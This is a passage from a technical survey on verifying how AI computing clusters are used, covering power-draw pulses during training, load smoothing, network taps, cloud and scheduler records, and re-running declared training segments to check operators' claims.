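Measuring power further from the GPUs also takes far fewer devices. Covering Meta's data centre would take about 83,000 probes on GPU cables or 2,300 rack meters, but only 60 meters at the main switchboards.

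### Why training pulses

In synchronous training, all the chips compute at once, then exchange and sum their gradients. While they compute, their tensor cores are almost fully busy and each chip draws close to its rated power. During the exchange, much of the arithmetic hardware sits idle and the power falls. Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, recorded this pattern in racks of H100s during a large production run. The swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. They warn that in the largest jobs such swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

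Estimates of the dip's depth differ. Choukse and colleagues write that a GPU's power can fall close to its idle level. Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) models the load on the grid, with power falling by about 30 per cent between phases and the computing phase taking up 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle. Kimpson and colleagues base their simulated training traces on this model. Software probably explains part of the difference between the estimates, since engineers try to overlap communication with computation, which makes the dip shallower.

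The cycle is still visible from far away because the chips' power draw rises and falls together. When 10,000 chips swing in step, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one chip, compared with only about 100 times if they swing independently and partly cancel out. Shorter features add up less well because the power peaks of different GPUs fall milliseconds apart even in synchronous training, as Ardestani and colleagues found. A meter that sums thousands of GPUs therefore blurs anything that brief.

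By contrast, the power draw of a single chip barely shows the cycle. When Kimpson and colleagues trained on one A100, which had no other chips to exchange gradients with, its power stayed within a few watts of 370 W.

The cycle's length also varies. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. A detector that looks for one fixed frequency would lose the signal, so Kimpson and colleagues use one that follows the frequency as it drifts.

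### Measured profiles of training and serving

In an early comparison, the POLCA study of 2023, Patel and colleagues measured the gap between the power AI servers were allowed to draw and their actual peak draw, with the aim of fitting more servers into existing data centres. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that POLCA found a gap of about 3 per cent for training, where all the servers peak together, and about 21 per cent for inference. Individual inference servers also had high peaks, but presumably at different times.

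Vercellino and colleagues made newer recordings on H100 servers at a US national laboratory, taking ten readings a second. They fine-tuned Llama-2 70B, an open language model, on 2 to 16 servers with four GPUs each. Power rose for about three minutes while the software loaded the model and data, then fluctuated rapidly, with occasional quiet stretches. Both the average power and the size of the fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of servers. Fluctuations from independent servers would have grown only with the square root of that number, so this is direct evidence that the servers' power rose and fell together, though the tests went only up to 64 GPUs.

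In the same recordings, part of a training job's power pattern came from inference (running the model). The combined power of 16 servers training an image generator ranged from about 12 to 48 kilowatts. The widest swings came when the software paused training to test the model by generating images.

Serving has a less regular power pattern than training. A server that answers live requests alternates between bursts of work and quieter periods, and the software adds and removes requests at every step, so its power draw should have no steady cycle. A server that works through a fixed batch of requests can stay close to its rated power. Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of serving power and have not checked it against measurements, so the contrast between training and serving at a facility meter is less certain than the training cycle itself.

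There are also few public measurements taken from outside the chips. Vercellino and colleagues relied on the chips' own power readings, and *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) notes that the gap between such readings and a wattmeter's varies by type of chip. Large cloud companies rarely publish their power data, and Vercellino and colleagues complain that the one profile these companies have published of a large training job has no absolute scale and lasts only a few minutes.

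### Smoothing the signal away

Grid operators have good reasons to want the training cycle removed. Generators and long transmission lines have natural frequencies, and a load that pulses at one of those frequencies can make the equipment oscillate. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida caused an oscillation of about 200 megawatts that stopped only when operators disconnected the unit. Choukse and colleagues note that a large training job could cause a larger oscillation. Siemens Energy's *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025) warns of damage to turbines and generators. Sudden changes in load are also a problem because power stations can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a jump in demand, according to Nvidia.

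Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies. The first is software that gives the GPU extra work whenever its activity drops. Their version, Firefly, runs matrix multiplications whose results nobody needs and slows the real job by less than 5 per cent.

The second is a feature of the GB200 that lets the operator limit how fast the chip's power rises and falls and set a minimum power draw during a job. The minimum can be set as high as 90 per cent of the chip's rated power, and brief peaks can still reach 110 per cent. In a simulation with the minimum at 90 per cent, the job used 10.5 per cent more energy. The feature may not hide training, because power can still vary by a fifth of the chip's rating, which could mean a swing of up to about 20 megawatts on a 100-megawatt job.

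The third method is to store energy in the rack. The storage charges while the chips communicate and discharges while they compute, which keeps the load on the power supply nearly flat without the chips spending power on useless work. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining rack storage with smoothing on the GPU, because storage large enough to cover the start and end of a job would be expensive.

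Some companies already use smoothing on very large clusters. Meta's engineers wrote a program that constantly runs filler multiplications and backs off when it detects that the real job needs the hardware. On a training cluster spanning a whole data-centre region, it removed the training pulses completely and affected performance by less than 3 per cent. Engineers can turn it on with a single setting. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* presents another software method. A Microsoft blog post, BrijeshW's *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters* (2025), lists stabilising the load among the problems the company had to solve to run its largest supercomputers. Rack storage is harder to introduce because it needs extra hardware, whereas Choukse and colleagues describe the software and GPU methods as readily available with the latest chips. None of these companies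 says what share of its clusters uses smoothing.

The type of smoothing matters a great deal to a verifier. When energy storage smooths the load, Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the store and the chips, where the load still pulses. A meter on the store itself would also work, because the store has to charge and discharge in time with the training. But if the stores are inside the racks, the verifier has to go back to metering thousands of racks.

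Filler work is harder to get around because it flattens the load at the chip itself, before any cable. Meta's filler can draw nearly 800 watts on an otherwise idle GPU. The chip actually performs the filler's multiplications, so they add to both the energy reading and any count of hardware operations without training anything. A very fast probe might still distinguish filler from training, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test this. The verifier could ask the owner to switch the smoothing off during an inspection, but an owner whose utility limits swings in its load would have a legitimate reason to refuse.

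## The case for watching traffic between chips

A training cluster's owner can flatten its power draw by running filler multiplications, but the chips still have to exchange gradients over cables. The owner can avoid most of this traffic only by switching to a training method that requires much less communication.

Network records also contain evidence of which chips work together, which chip counters and power meters don't provide. Networks send data in packets, and each packet normally carries the addresses of its sender and receiver. Traffic therefore shows which chips exchanged data, while a scheduler's log lists only the chips assigned to a job. O'Gara and colleagues argue that knowing which chips and network parts were connected during a run would help a verifier check the developer's claims about it.

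### The networks in a cluster

Two networks carry data between AI chips: short-range links within a server or rack, such as NVLink or, inside AMD servers, xGMI (Juniper, *AMD Configuration*), and a longer-range network beyond them. The short-range links are mostly copper, which is cheap but works at their speeds only over a few metres. The longer-range network runs through adapters (network cards) and switches, mostly over optical fibre. Doddapaneni's (2025) slides on networks for AI list 100,000 adapters, 1,200 switches and more than 600,000 optical cables for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

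Clusters also need a storage network, which connects the servers to their files, and a front-end network, which connects them to the outside world. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates the cost of monitoring the different networks as a share of the data centre's cost.

| Network | Typical AI traffic | Estimated cost of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range links | Intermediate results of a model split across chips | No firm estimate for copper links |
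| Longer-range network | Gradients, expert routing, cached prompt data | 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, recording random samples |
| Storage network | Training data, model weights, saved copies of a model in training | 0.3 to 0.5 per cent |
| Front-end network | Prompts, answers, commands, administrators' log-ins | Less than 0.01 per cent |

Some clusters run storage and front-end traffic through the same switches, so a verifier has to trace the cables in each building before deciding where to monitor.

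### What adapters and switches record

A network adapter counts the bytes and packets it sends and receives. A switch keeps the same counts for each port and can also read the addresses in the packet headers. In Doddapaneni's cluster, each GPU has its own adapter, so an address on the longer-range network identifies a single GPU.

How precisely the counters show the timing of traffic depends on how often someone reads them. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) used standard monitoring software that took a reading every 15 seconds. Exchanging gradients produces bursts that last milliseconds, so the paper's graphs show training traffic as a flat line. Special equipment can time traffic much more precisely; one commercial recorder for financial trading networks marks each packet's arrival to within a tenth of a nanosecond.

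If the traffic is unencrypted, suitable equipment can also copy its contents, including prompts, weights and gradients. Cankaya reports that Google's, Amazon's and AMD's AI chips do not encrypt the links between them, while Nvidia is moving towards encrypting NVLink and storage traffic. Encryption hides the contents but leaves the amount and timing of the traffic visible. An owner can often save the keys and decrypt the traffic for a verifier later, but not if the keys never leave a trusted execution environment.

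### How chips share gradients

Training software moves data between chips with a small set of collective operations. Three of them matter most here:

- In a **reduce-scatter**, the chips add up their tables of numbers, and each chip ends up with one part of the total.
- In an **all-gather**, each chip sends its part to the others, so that every chip ends up with the whole table.
- In an **all-reduce**, every chip ends up with the whole total. Software can perform it as a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather.

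Suppose a developer trains N copies of a model, called replicas, on different shares of each batch. Every replica computes S bytes of gradients. In a ring all-reduce, the replicas form a circle and cut their gradients into N pieces. In each round, every replica sends one piece, of size S/N, to its neighbour. The reduce-scatter takes N − 1 rounds and the all-gather takes another N − 1, so each replica sends

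2 × (N − 1)/N × S

A model with 70 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients has 140 GB of gradients, at two bytes per parameter. With 8 replicas, each one sends 245 GB per training step. With 64 replicas, each sends about 276 GB, and the amount approaches 280 GB as more replicas are added. Each replica receives as much as it sends.

A replica of this size normally occupies many chips, which split the traffic. With 64 chips, each sends about 4.4 GB per step, which takes at least 0.09 seconds through a 400-gigabit adapter.

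Many developers use fully sharded training instead, where each chip stores only part of the weights. The chips all-gather the weights before using them and reduce-scatter the gradients afterwards. For the same number of workers, this moves at least as much data as the all-reduce.

### Gradients compared with text

The text of a chatbot's answer takes only a few bytes per token, but the message format that carries each token to the user brings the total to about 250 bytes. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 Nvidia GPUs could produce 385,000 tokens a second, which would amount to about 96 MB a second. At that rate, the unit would take 49 minutes to send as much data as one replica of the 70-billion-parameter model sends in a single training step.

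Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two servers with two A100s each. It averaged 2 to 3 GB a second when they fine-tuned two small language models across both servers, and about 10 kB a second during inference. They suggest capping this traffic at 1 MB a second, which would leave room for inference but make ordinary training impractically slow.

Even in these small tests, some legitimate work approached or exceeded the cap. Generating one image every two seconds caused peaks of 700 kB a second, and loading a model onto the servers went over the cap. At 1 MB a second, loading the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending new weights through a server that the verifier trusts. They also point out that weights travel in only one direction when a model is loaded, while gradients are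 exchanged in both.

The tests leave out the hardest case for this method, which is serving a large model from many servers at once, as companies often do. Sarbakysh and Moskvin served their largest language model, with 70 billion parameters, from two GPUs in a single server, so the GPUs never had to send intermediate results to the other machine.

### Heavy traffic in serving clusters

Serving a large model can move a great deal of data between chips, for three main reasons.

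Several chips often share the work of each layer. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* notes that this requires a continuous exchange of intermediate results. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and represents each token internally as 8,192 numbers. If eight chips share every layer, they typically need two all-reduces per layer. With 16-bit numbers, each chip sends about 4.6 MB per token according to the ring formula, roughly a million times the size of the token's text. Operators usually keep this traffic on the short-range links.

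Expert routing is another source of traffic between chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many specialised blocks of weights, called experts, which sit on different chips. The chips must send each token's data to the right experts and collect the results, layer after layer. According to figures that Cankaya cites, the Chinese company DeepSeek spread each decode unit for its large models over 18 servers, which meant that much of this traffic had to cross the longer-range network.

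Operators also often run prefill and decode on different servers, so after reading a prompt, the prefill server has to send its cached results to the decode server. For Llama 3.1 70B with 16-bit numbers, the cache takes about 330 kB per token, so a 10,000-token prompt produces 3.3 GB. A server that handled one such prompt a second would send more data than Sarbakysh and Moskvin's training runs did.

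A verifier who measures only the volume of traffic between two servers could therefore mistake serving for training. Cankaya's designs address this by drawing the boundary around all the chips that serve one copy of a model. Traffic from split layers, expert routing and cached prompts then stays inside, and mostly text crosses the boundary. Gradients also cross it if the chips inside are training a model together with chips outside.

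Tapping traffic at the edge of a group of tightly connected chips works less well as the groups get larger. Google can join more than 9,000 of its TPU chips in one pod. Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could take place inside such a pod without any gradients crossing a tap at its edge.

### Copying the traffic

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own monitor "trivially spoofable" because it runs as software on the owner's machines. A network tap avoids this problem by copying the traffic on a cable to a separate device that the verifier controls.

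Optical fibre is the easiest to tap. A passive splitter, made of glass fibres fused together, sends a fixed share of the light into a second cable. It has no software and adds almost no delay. Cankaya suggests diverting 5 or 10 per cent of the light. But fast links have little light to spare, and Cankaya expects even a 10 per cent split to cause measurably more link failures across a large cluster. The cheaper type of fibre common inside groups of Nvidia servers has even less to spare, so owners might have to replace the optical transceivers at the ends of the cables.

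Copper is harder to tap because the tap must receive the electrical signal and send it on again. Alternatively, the manufacturer could add a monitoring output to its switch chips. Cankaya expects either approach to need at least a year before manufacturing could start. Meanwhile, more traffic is moving onto copper, which Nvidia already uses to connect 72 GPUs in one rack.

Tapping each chip's connections to its memory and to other chips would reveal the most, but Baker and colleagues judge this very difficult because the links carry around a terabyte of data a second and the memory sits in the same package as the chip. Taps between servers would handle about a tenth as much data, but storing all of it would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so Baker and colleagues propose that the taps record random samples.

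Those samples would include kernels, and trusted chips would re-run some to check that their instructions do what the owner says. The verifier would then have to show that the cluster ran only the code its owner declared, either by predicting the traffic this code should produce or by reconstructing the code from the traffic. Baker and colleagues describe this step as an unsolved problem.

Cankaya has worked out how sampling could cover the longer-range network. The links from one 256-GPU unit to other units can have a combined capacity of 204.8 terabits a second. Each link would have a splitter, and an optical switch would connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. The owner would not know which link was being recorded. Sampling 0.01 per cent of the capacity would require about $25,000 of equipment, or 0.2 per cent of the unit's price. At that rate, the recorder would capture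 an average of 28 MB of gradients per step from each replica in the 70-billion-parameter example. The verifier would still need to re-run part of a declared run to find out whether the gradients belong to it.

### Keeping the contents secret

Developers will not give a rival government a copy of their traffic, so the low-trust design in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sends the verifier only hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of data. Nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash, and the hash alone doesn't reveal the contents.

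In this design, taps sit on the front-end links of each monitored group of chips and hash everything that passes. The owner keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre. These computers check the data against the hashes, re-run the declared work and release only a verdict.

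The owner also needs to know that the tap isn't leaking secrets. A splitter on the tap's output gives the owner a copy of every hash, which the owner can check by recomputing it from its own records. The owner's equipment then converts the light into an electrical signal and back, to remove any information hidden in the light or its timing. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the hashes haven't changed. The taps don't send timestamps, because someone could hide data in their last digits.

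An owner could also smuggle out the results of undeclared work by hiding them in packet headers or small delays. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a gateway to remove such channels. Cankaya roughly estimates that 100 bits a second might still get through a tapped front-end link. At that speed, sending out 140 GB of weights would take more than 350 years. But text compressed to two bytes per token could get out at about six tokens a second, enough for a secret user to receive answers from a hidden model.

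Another proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, limits what an owner could hide in the answers themselves. The verifier checks how well a permitted computation predicts each output token. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the token can carry.

Front-end taps are better suited to monitoring serving than training. To monitor training, Cankaya would either put the boundary around the whole cluster used for the run or tap the networks that carry gradients and saved models. With the larger boundary, the gradients never cross a tap, so the verifier has to rely on the files and commands that go in and out. The second option would capture the gradients, but it depends on optical sampling that nobody has yet shown to work under realistic conditions at the speeds of those networks.

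### What engineers have built

Stock exchanges already use much of the equipment. Deutsche Börse, the German exchange, installed 60 devices to copy, timestamp and record traffic on its network in Frankfurt. Researchers at Rice University built a switch that removes hidden messages from packet headers and timing. But the switch was reprogrammable, and Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need circuits that are harder to tamper with.

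Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Ulyssean and the hardware firm Amodo have built prototype taps for AI clusters. Amodo has also built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of a tray of chips. Such devices would still have to be installed securely in working data centres. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises Amodo's own review of progress, in which Amodo rates the work on assuring that taps are correctly installed, and the work on physical security and audits, as "not on track".

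## The case for schedulers and cloud records

Cloud companies already record which customer rented which chips and for how long, for billing. A regulator could start using these records without new hardware, whereas network taps for AI clusters are still prototypes. The records also identify the customer, which chip counters and power meters don't.

Heim and colleagues make the most detailed case for relying on schedulers and cloud records. They compare cloud companies to banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. There are far fewer companies that can rent out enough chips for a frontier training run than there are banks, and few of their customers rent on that scale. A customer that rented 1,000 H100s for a year, for instance, could not have reached 10^26 operations even if every chip ran at its peak rate, so the provider could rule out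 a run of that size from the bill alone.

Billing also gives both sides a reason to check the figures. A customer will dispute a bill for chips it did not get, and a provider that records too few hours loses money. This safeguard fails if the provider and the customer both want to hide a run.

### What cloud companies already collect

Heim and colleagues sort providers' data into five groups, drawing on interviews, public information and the privacy policies of companies such as Amazon, CoreWeave and Lambda.

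| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing data | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Only by changing the work, probably at a cost in performance |
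| Server readings | Chip utilisation, memory traffic | Some do | Only by changing the work, probably at a cost in performance |
| Contents of the work | Code, data, training settings | No | Does not arise |

The interviews covered six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. Heim and colleagues report that providers often already collect the cluster and server readings and use them to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. The evidence is encouraging but thin, because the paper gives this finding in one sentence and does not specify how many of the six collect which readings. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research that uses similar data from their own clusters, so the claim is easier to believe for the largest companies.

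The customer's name is a large part of these records' appeal, but it is also the easiest item to falsify. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing enhanced due diligence from finance, where a bank may commission an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns a high-risk customer. Such reports would be far too expensive for every cloud account, but they seem feasible for the few that rent tens of thousands of chips.

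### What a scheduler stores

A scheduler's log has more detail than a bill. The schedulers Slurm and Kubernetes are especially common in AI clusters. Slurm comes from supercomputing and assigns servers to jobs waiting in a queue. Kubernetes, which began at Google, runs programs in containers, each started from an image that packages a program with the software it needs. Both store facts about allocation, which the scheduler has to get right to run the job, along with labels that the user typed.

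| Field | Where the entry comes from | Fact or label? |
|---|---|---|
| Account, or namespace in Kubernetes | The user picks one that an administrator has set up | Fact about which account held the chips, but not about who is behind it |
| Job name | The user types it | Label |
| Chips requested, time limit | The user types them | Fact about the request, not about what the job needed |
| Chips granted, and on which servers | The scheduler | Fact |
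| Start and end times | The scheduler | Fact |
| Command or container image | The user types it | Label, though it does identify the file that the cluster launched |
| Exit status | The program returns a code, which the scheduler stores | Fact if the scheduler stopped the job; otherwise the program's own report |

One job in the log can include several training runs. Cankur's 2026 doctoral thesis at the University of Maryland, *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications*, explains that one Slurm job can launch several programs. Slurm calls each launch a job step and records its times and command separately. But a single program can also train several models in succession, and the log would then have only one entry for all of them. Kubernetes does not keep a lasting archive of finished jobs, so an operator who wants one has to export the records to another system.

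The text users type when submitting a job is a poor guide to the type of work, even when nobody is trying to mislead. Cankur, who also led the Perlmutter study of chip counters, looked for machine-learning jobs in that supercomputer's 2023 records by searching the submission commands for 18 keywords, including "pytorch", "epoch", "training" and "inference". Cankur's thesis acknowledges that this method can miss some machine-learning jobs and wrongly include other work. For example, the search would miss a language model launched from a script called "run" but include a physics program with "detection" in its file name. The method was adequate for a rough comparison between machine learning and other science, but it could not separate training from serving.

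### Managed services, virtual machines and bare metal

How much of the scheduler's log a cloud company can see depends on what it rents out.

In a managed training service, the customer supplies data and chooses settings, and the provider's software runs the job. The provider therefore has the full scheduler log and often the settings, such as which model the customer started from. Some services accept a customer's own container. The provider then knows which container ran, but not necessarily what the program inside it did. Frontier developers write their own training software, so they are unlikely to use the more restrictive services.

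A customer who rents virtual machines gets what look like ordinary servers, each with its own operating system. The provider uses software called a hypervisor to divide the physical hardware between these virtual machines. Customers with large clusters usually install their own copy of Slurm or Kubernetes, so there are two schedulers. The provider's scheduler might record that a customer had 2,000 servers from March to August, while the customer's scheduler records the jobs that ran on them. The provider has no copy of those job records. The hypervisor can supply some hardware readings, but clouds often give a virtual machine direct control of its GPUs. In that case, the provider may be unable to read most of the GPUs' counters unless the customer installs a monitoring program.

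Bare-metal rental also removes the hypervisor, and the customer is responsible for all the software on the servers. The provider's administrative records show only who rented which hardware and when. Its only other data are readings from its own switches and power meters. A company that owns its cluster has no outside provider. It runs the only scheduler and may never issue a bill.

The largest AI jobs usually run on hardware dedicated to a single customer, according to Heim and colleagues. So the arrangement that lets the provider see the most is probably the least common one for the runs regulators care about.

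### Joining job records to other readings

Job records are more useful when combined with readings from other layers. Perlmutter reads the counters on each server's four network cards every second, and Cankur used Slurm's log to match each reading to a job, as in the study of chip counters. Jobs on Perlmutter never share a server, so its network counters don't mix traffic from different jobs.

To predict which runs would be unusually slow, Cankur first had to find repeated runs of the same program without looking at anyone's code. In the thesis, Cankur grouped runs by three Slurm fields: the number of servers, the time limit and the name of the program. After filtering, 21 groups remained, with 13,158 runs from two month-long periods in 2025. For each group, Cankur trained a model to predict from network readings whether a run would be slow compared with the group's fastest run. Readings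 from the job's own servers worked best, and the first eight minutes of readings were enough for many jobs that ran much longer.

Cankur tried two definitions of "slow", each with 15 of the groups. Under one, nine groups scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed slow runs and false alarms. Under the other, ten scored at least 0.90.

The grouping is more interesting to a verifier than the predictions because it suggests that a few administrative fields can identify repeated runs of one program among thousands of jobs. Cankur did not have the input files needed to confirm this. Users also choose the time limit and the program's name, and Perlmutter's users had no reason to disguise either. A tenant could break up the groups by renaming the program before each launch.

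Nvidia's Minerva platform, launched on 22 October 2026, joins these sources automatically. It takes in data from GPUs, networks, storage, schedulers and the jobs themselves. *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Minerva maps the GPUs, network cards, switches and cables in a cluster and the jobs running on them. An operator can use the map to trace a slow training job to a faulty part. The software also groups related alerts and suggests repairs, according to *NVIDIA launches Minerva to spot AI factory faults early* (Lagonsin, 2026).

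The cloud company IREN already runs Minerva, and IBM, Lambda and Tesla are among the companies that plan to. However, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Adds Workload Monitoring to Its Minerva AI Factory Platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia lists version 1.0.0 as a pre-release beta with limited access. Nvidia describes a similar tool, NACPS, which also combines a map of the cluster with a map of its jobs. The underlying method is the one Cankur used. Nvidia's *telemetry and observability* guide tells operators to match readings by time and resource identifier to attribute each reading to the right tenant.

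A map of the chips and cables each job uses is close to what a verifier would want. But Nvidia designed these tools to help operators get more work out of their hardware. An inspector using Minerva would see the operator's copy, which depends on data from the operator's own scheduler and drivers.

Another recent Nvidia feature, the runtime inventory, deals with the container image field. Users normally identify an image by a name and a tag such as "latest", but a tag can point to different images at different times. Nvidia's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) warns that two servers can therefore run different code under the same tag. To address this, Nvidia includes k8s-aibom, an open-source tool from Google, in its software for setting up GPU clusters. The tool monitors what Kubernetes is running and writes an inventory record for each AI workload it recognises.

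This should help a company check whether the software on its servers has passed a security review, but it would help a verifier much less. The inventory covers only supported types of workload that show a recognised sign of AI, so a developer could keep a training program out of it by removing those signs. Only two ready-made configurations include the tool by default, and both are for inference. Operators can add it to other configurations for Google's Kubernetes service and can turn it off with a single setting.

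### Reserved chips and busy chips

An allocation record shows that a customer had the chips, but not how heavily the customer used them. Heim and colleagues therefore distinguish a theoretical compute budget, which is the computation the allocated chips could have done, from an empirical one, which providers estimate from hardware readings.

A job can hold far more chips than it uses. Perlmutter assigns whole servers to jobs, which leaves some chips unused, and 85 per cent of its jobs in March 2025 held a single server. Cankur found that average GPU utilisation was highest, at 47 to 48 per cent, for jobs with 33 to 512 GPUs. Among larger jobs, the median was only about 20 per cent, even though GPU utilisation tends to overstate how hard a chip is working. An AI company that pays for tens of thousands of chips presumably keeps them busier than scientists on a shared machine do, but some will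 still sit idle during repairs, debugging and restarts.

Idle time can only make the theoretical budget too high. Allocation records are therefore good evidence that a customer stayed below a threshold but poor evidence that it exceeded one. To establish that it did, the verifier would also need to know how busy the chips were. The customer's total could still be too low if it also used chips from another provider.

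### Privacy duties

Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code and data without permission, except to keep the cluster working or when the law requires it. Hardware readings are less sensitive, but Heim and colleagues caution that detailed readings from a server might reveal something about the customer's data. They want cloud companies to state in their terms of service which readings they collect, how they store them and what they use them for.

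Privacy law is probably a smaller obstacle within one country than it first appears, because laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals and put fewer limits on data about companies, and the relevant customers are mostly large companies. Cross-border reporting is harder. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive agreements on transferring personal data from the EU to the US, and Heim and colleagues expect similar challenges if US providers have to report on European customers. They suggest providers could report to the government of the allied country where the customer has its headquarters.

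They also suggest that providers could keep most of the data to themselves and contact the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect customers' secrets, but each provider would be deciding whether to report a customer it earns money from.

### Logs that the owner writes

When a developer owns its cluster, the people who keep the log work for the company under investigation. Slurm stores its accounting records in an ordinary database, which an administrator can edit. The developer could delete a job's record, change its dates, or run the program without using the scheduler.

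Other readings can expose such gaps, unless the owner has falsified those too. For a thesis, Cankur matched Perlmutter's GPU readings to Slurm's log and discarded any that belonged to no job. A verifier would want to examine those readings first, because a busy chip with no job suggests the log is incomplete.

Heim and colleagues would give companies that supply their own computing the same duties as commercial providers, so that a developer could not escape the rules by calling its use internal. They recognise that these companies have unusually strong incentives to misreport, and propose whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and possibly licences for compute providers. They also support a registry of AI chip sales and transfers, which would give a government its own count of an owner's chips. Without an outside count, the owner's scheduler log deserves no more trust than anything else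 the owner says about its work. If the registry showed that a company had bought 50,000 chips and its log covered only 20,000, inspectors could ask where the other 30,000 were.

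## The case for declaring the work and checking the declaration

A verifier who has only counters, meters, taps and scheduler logs must guess at things the operator already knows, such as which model it trained and on what data. Some researchers would make the operator declare those facts and use hardware evidence only to test the declaration. The declaration deserves no trust on its own, but it gives the verifier something specific to check. Checking that a named program turns a given input into a given output is much easier than working out from power draw what an unknown program was doing, because the verifier can run the named program again.

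Some rules are also impossible to check from totals. Cankaya, who designed the low-trust system of network taps described earlier, considers an agreement that requires approval for every model before use and bans using AI for purposes such as fraud. Even a perfect count of training operations would reveal little about whether a country was following either rule. Baker and colleagues similarly find that most verification consists of identifying the models, data and code that an operator used.

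### Snapshots, transcripts and re-run segments

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early version of this approach for large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme works like this:

1. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
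2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with enough information to show how the run produced those weights.
3. An inspector retrieves snapshots and asks the developer which run each one came from.
4. The verifier picks segments of the transcript at random, re-runs them and compares the results with the developer's records.
5. Governments track the supply of AI chips, so that nobody can build up a large stock that inspectors never see.

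Without the snapshots, a developer could hand over a flawless transcript of a small, legal run while its chips trained something larger. A snapshot that doesn't fit any transcript would expose the larger run. But a snapshot is a table of numbers that doesn't show how much computation produced it, so the verifier also needs the transcript.

Re-running a segment works because each training step follows from the one before. If Wₜ is the state of the model after step t, Dₜ is the next batch of data and s is the list of settings, then

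Wₜ₊₁ = U(Wₜ, Dₜ, s)

where U is the training step. The verifier loads a saved state, or checkpoint, runs the steps that the transcript lists and compares the result with the next checkpoint. It can check segments in any order, since each depends only on its own starting point and data.

The verifier does not need to re-run everything. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is about

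(1 − f)^k

Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and falsifies a tenth of them. Checking 30 segments at random would miss all the false ones only about 4 per cent of the time, and would require 3 per cent of the original computation. For a run of 10^26 operations, that would still take 1,000 H100s about three months.

The fewer segments are false, the more checks the verifier needs to find one. If only one in a hundred were false, it would need about 300 checks for the same confidence. Dividing the run into 10,000 shorter segments would keep the share the verifier has to repeat at 3 per cent, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. A checkpoint often takes about 12 bytes per parameter, because it holds a 32-bit copy of each weight and two running averages of its gradient. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is 840 GB per checkpoint, or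 8.4 million GB for 10,000 of them.

Shavit's scheme still relies on the chip's firmware to save accurate snapshots, so it has the same weakness as on-chip counters. It also needs a way to stop developers from forging transcripts. Shavit calls this problem a new variant of "proof of learning", the problem of proving that a particular training process produced a set of weights.

### Replaying work despite rounding errors

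An honest re-run may not give exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would come to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would come to 101. GPUs can add the same numbers in different orders depending on the chip, the software and the other requests they are processing.

One answer is to accept small differences. In the system described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a company that fine-tunes or runs a model for a client divides the work into blocks and records hashes of the data. The client re-runs some blocks inside a trusted execution environment. Matching hashes show that nobody has altered the records, and results that agree within the expected rounding error show that the company did the computation correctly. The client can check many blocks at once on separate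 machines.

But an operator can exploit any tolerance, for example by hiding messages in a model's outputs or slipping undeclared requests into a batch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that a verifier may not need a tolerance for inference. Two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers, gave repeatable results without the settings that force repeatability and slow the work down. The operator has to record the conditions of each run, because they can change the results. The software must also avoid atomic functions, which can let parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

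Cankaya also reproduced the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs in software, so the verifier would not need the same type of chip as the operator. Rounding errors can then serve as evidence of which hardware and software produced an answer. An exact replay of large-scale training would be harder, because it would also have to reproduce the order in which thousands of chips summed their gradients.

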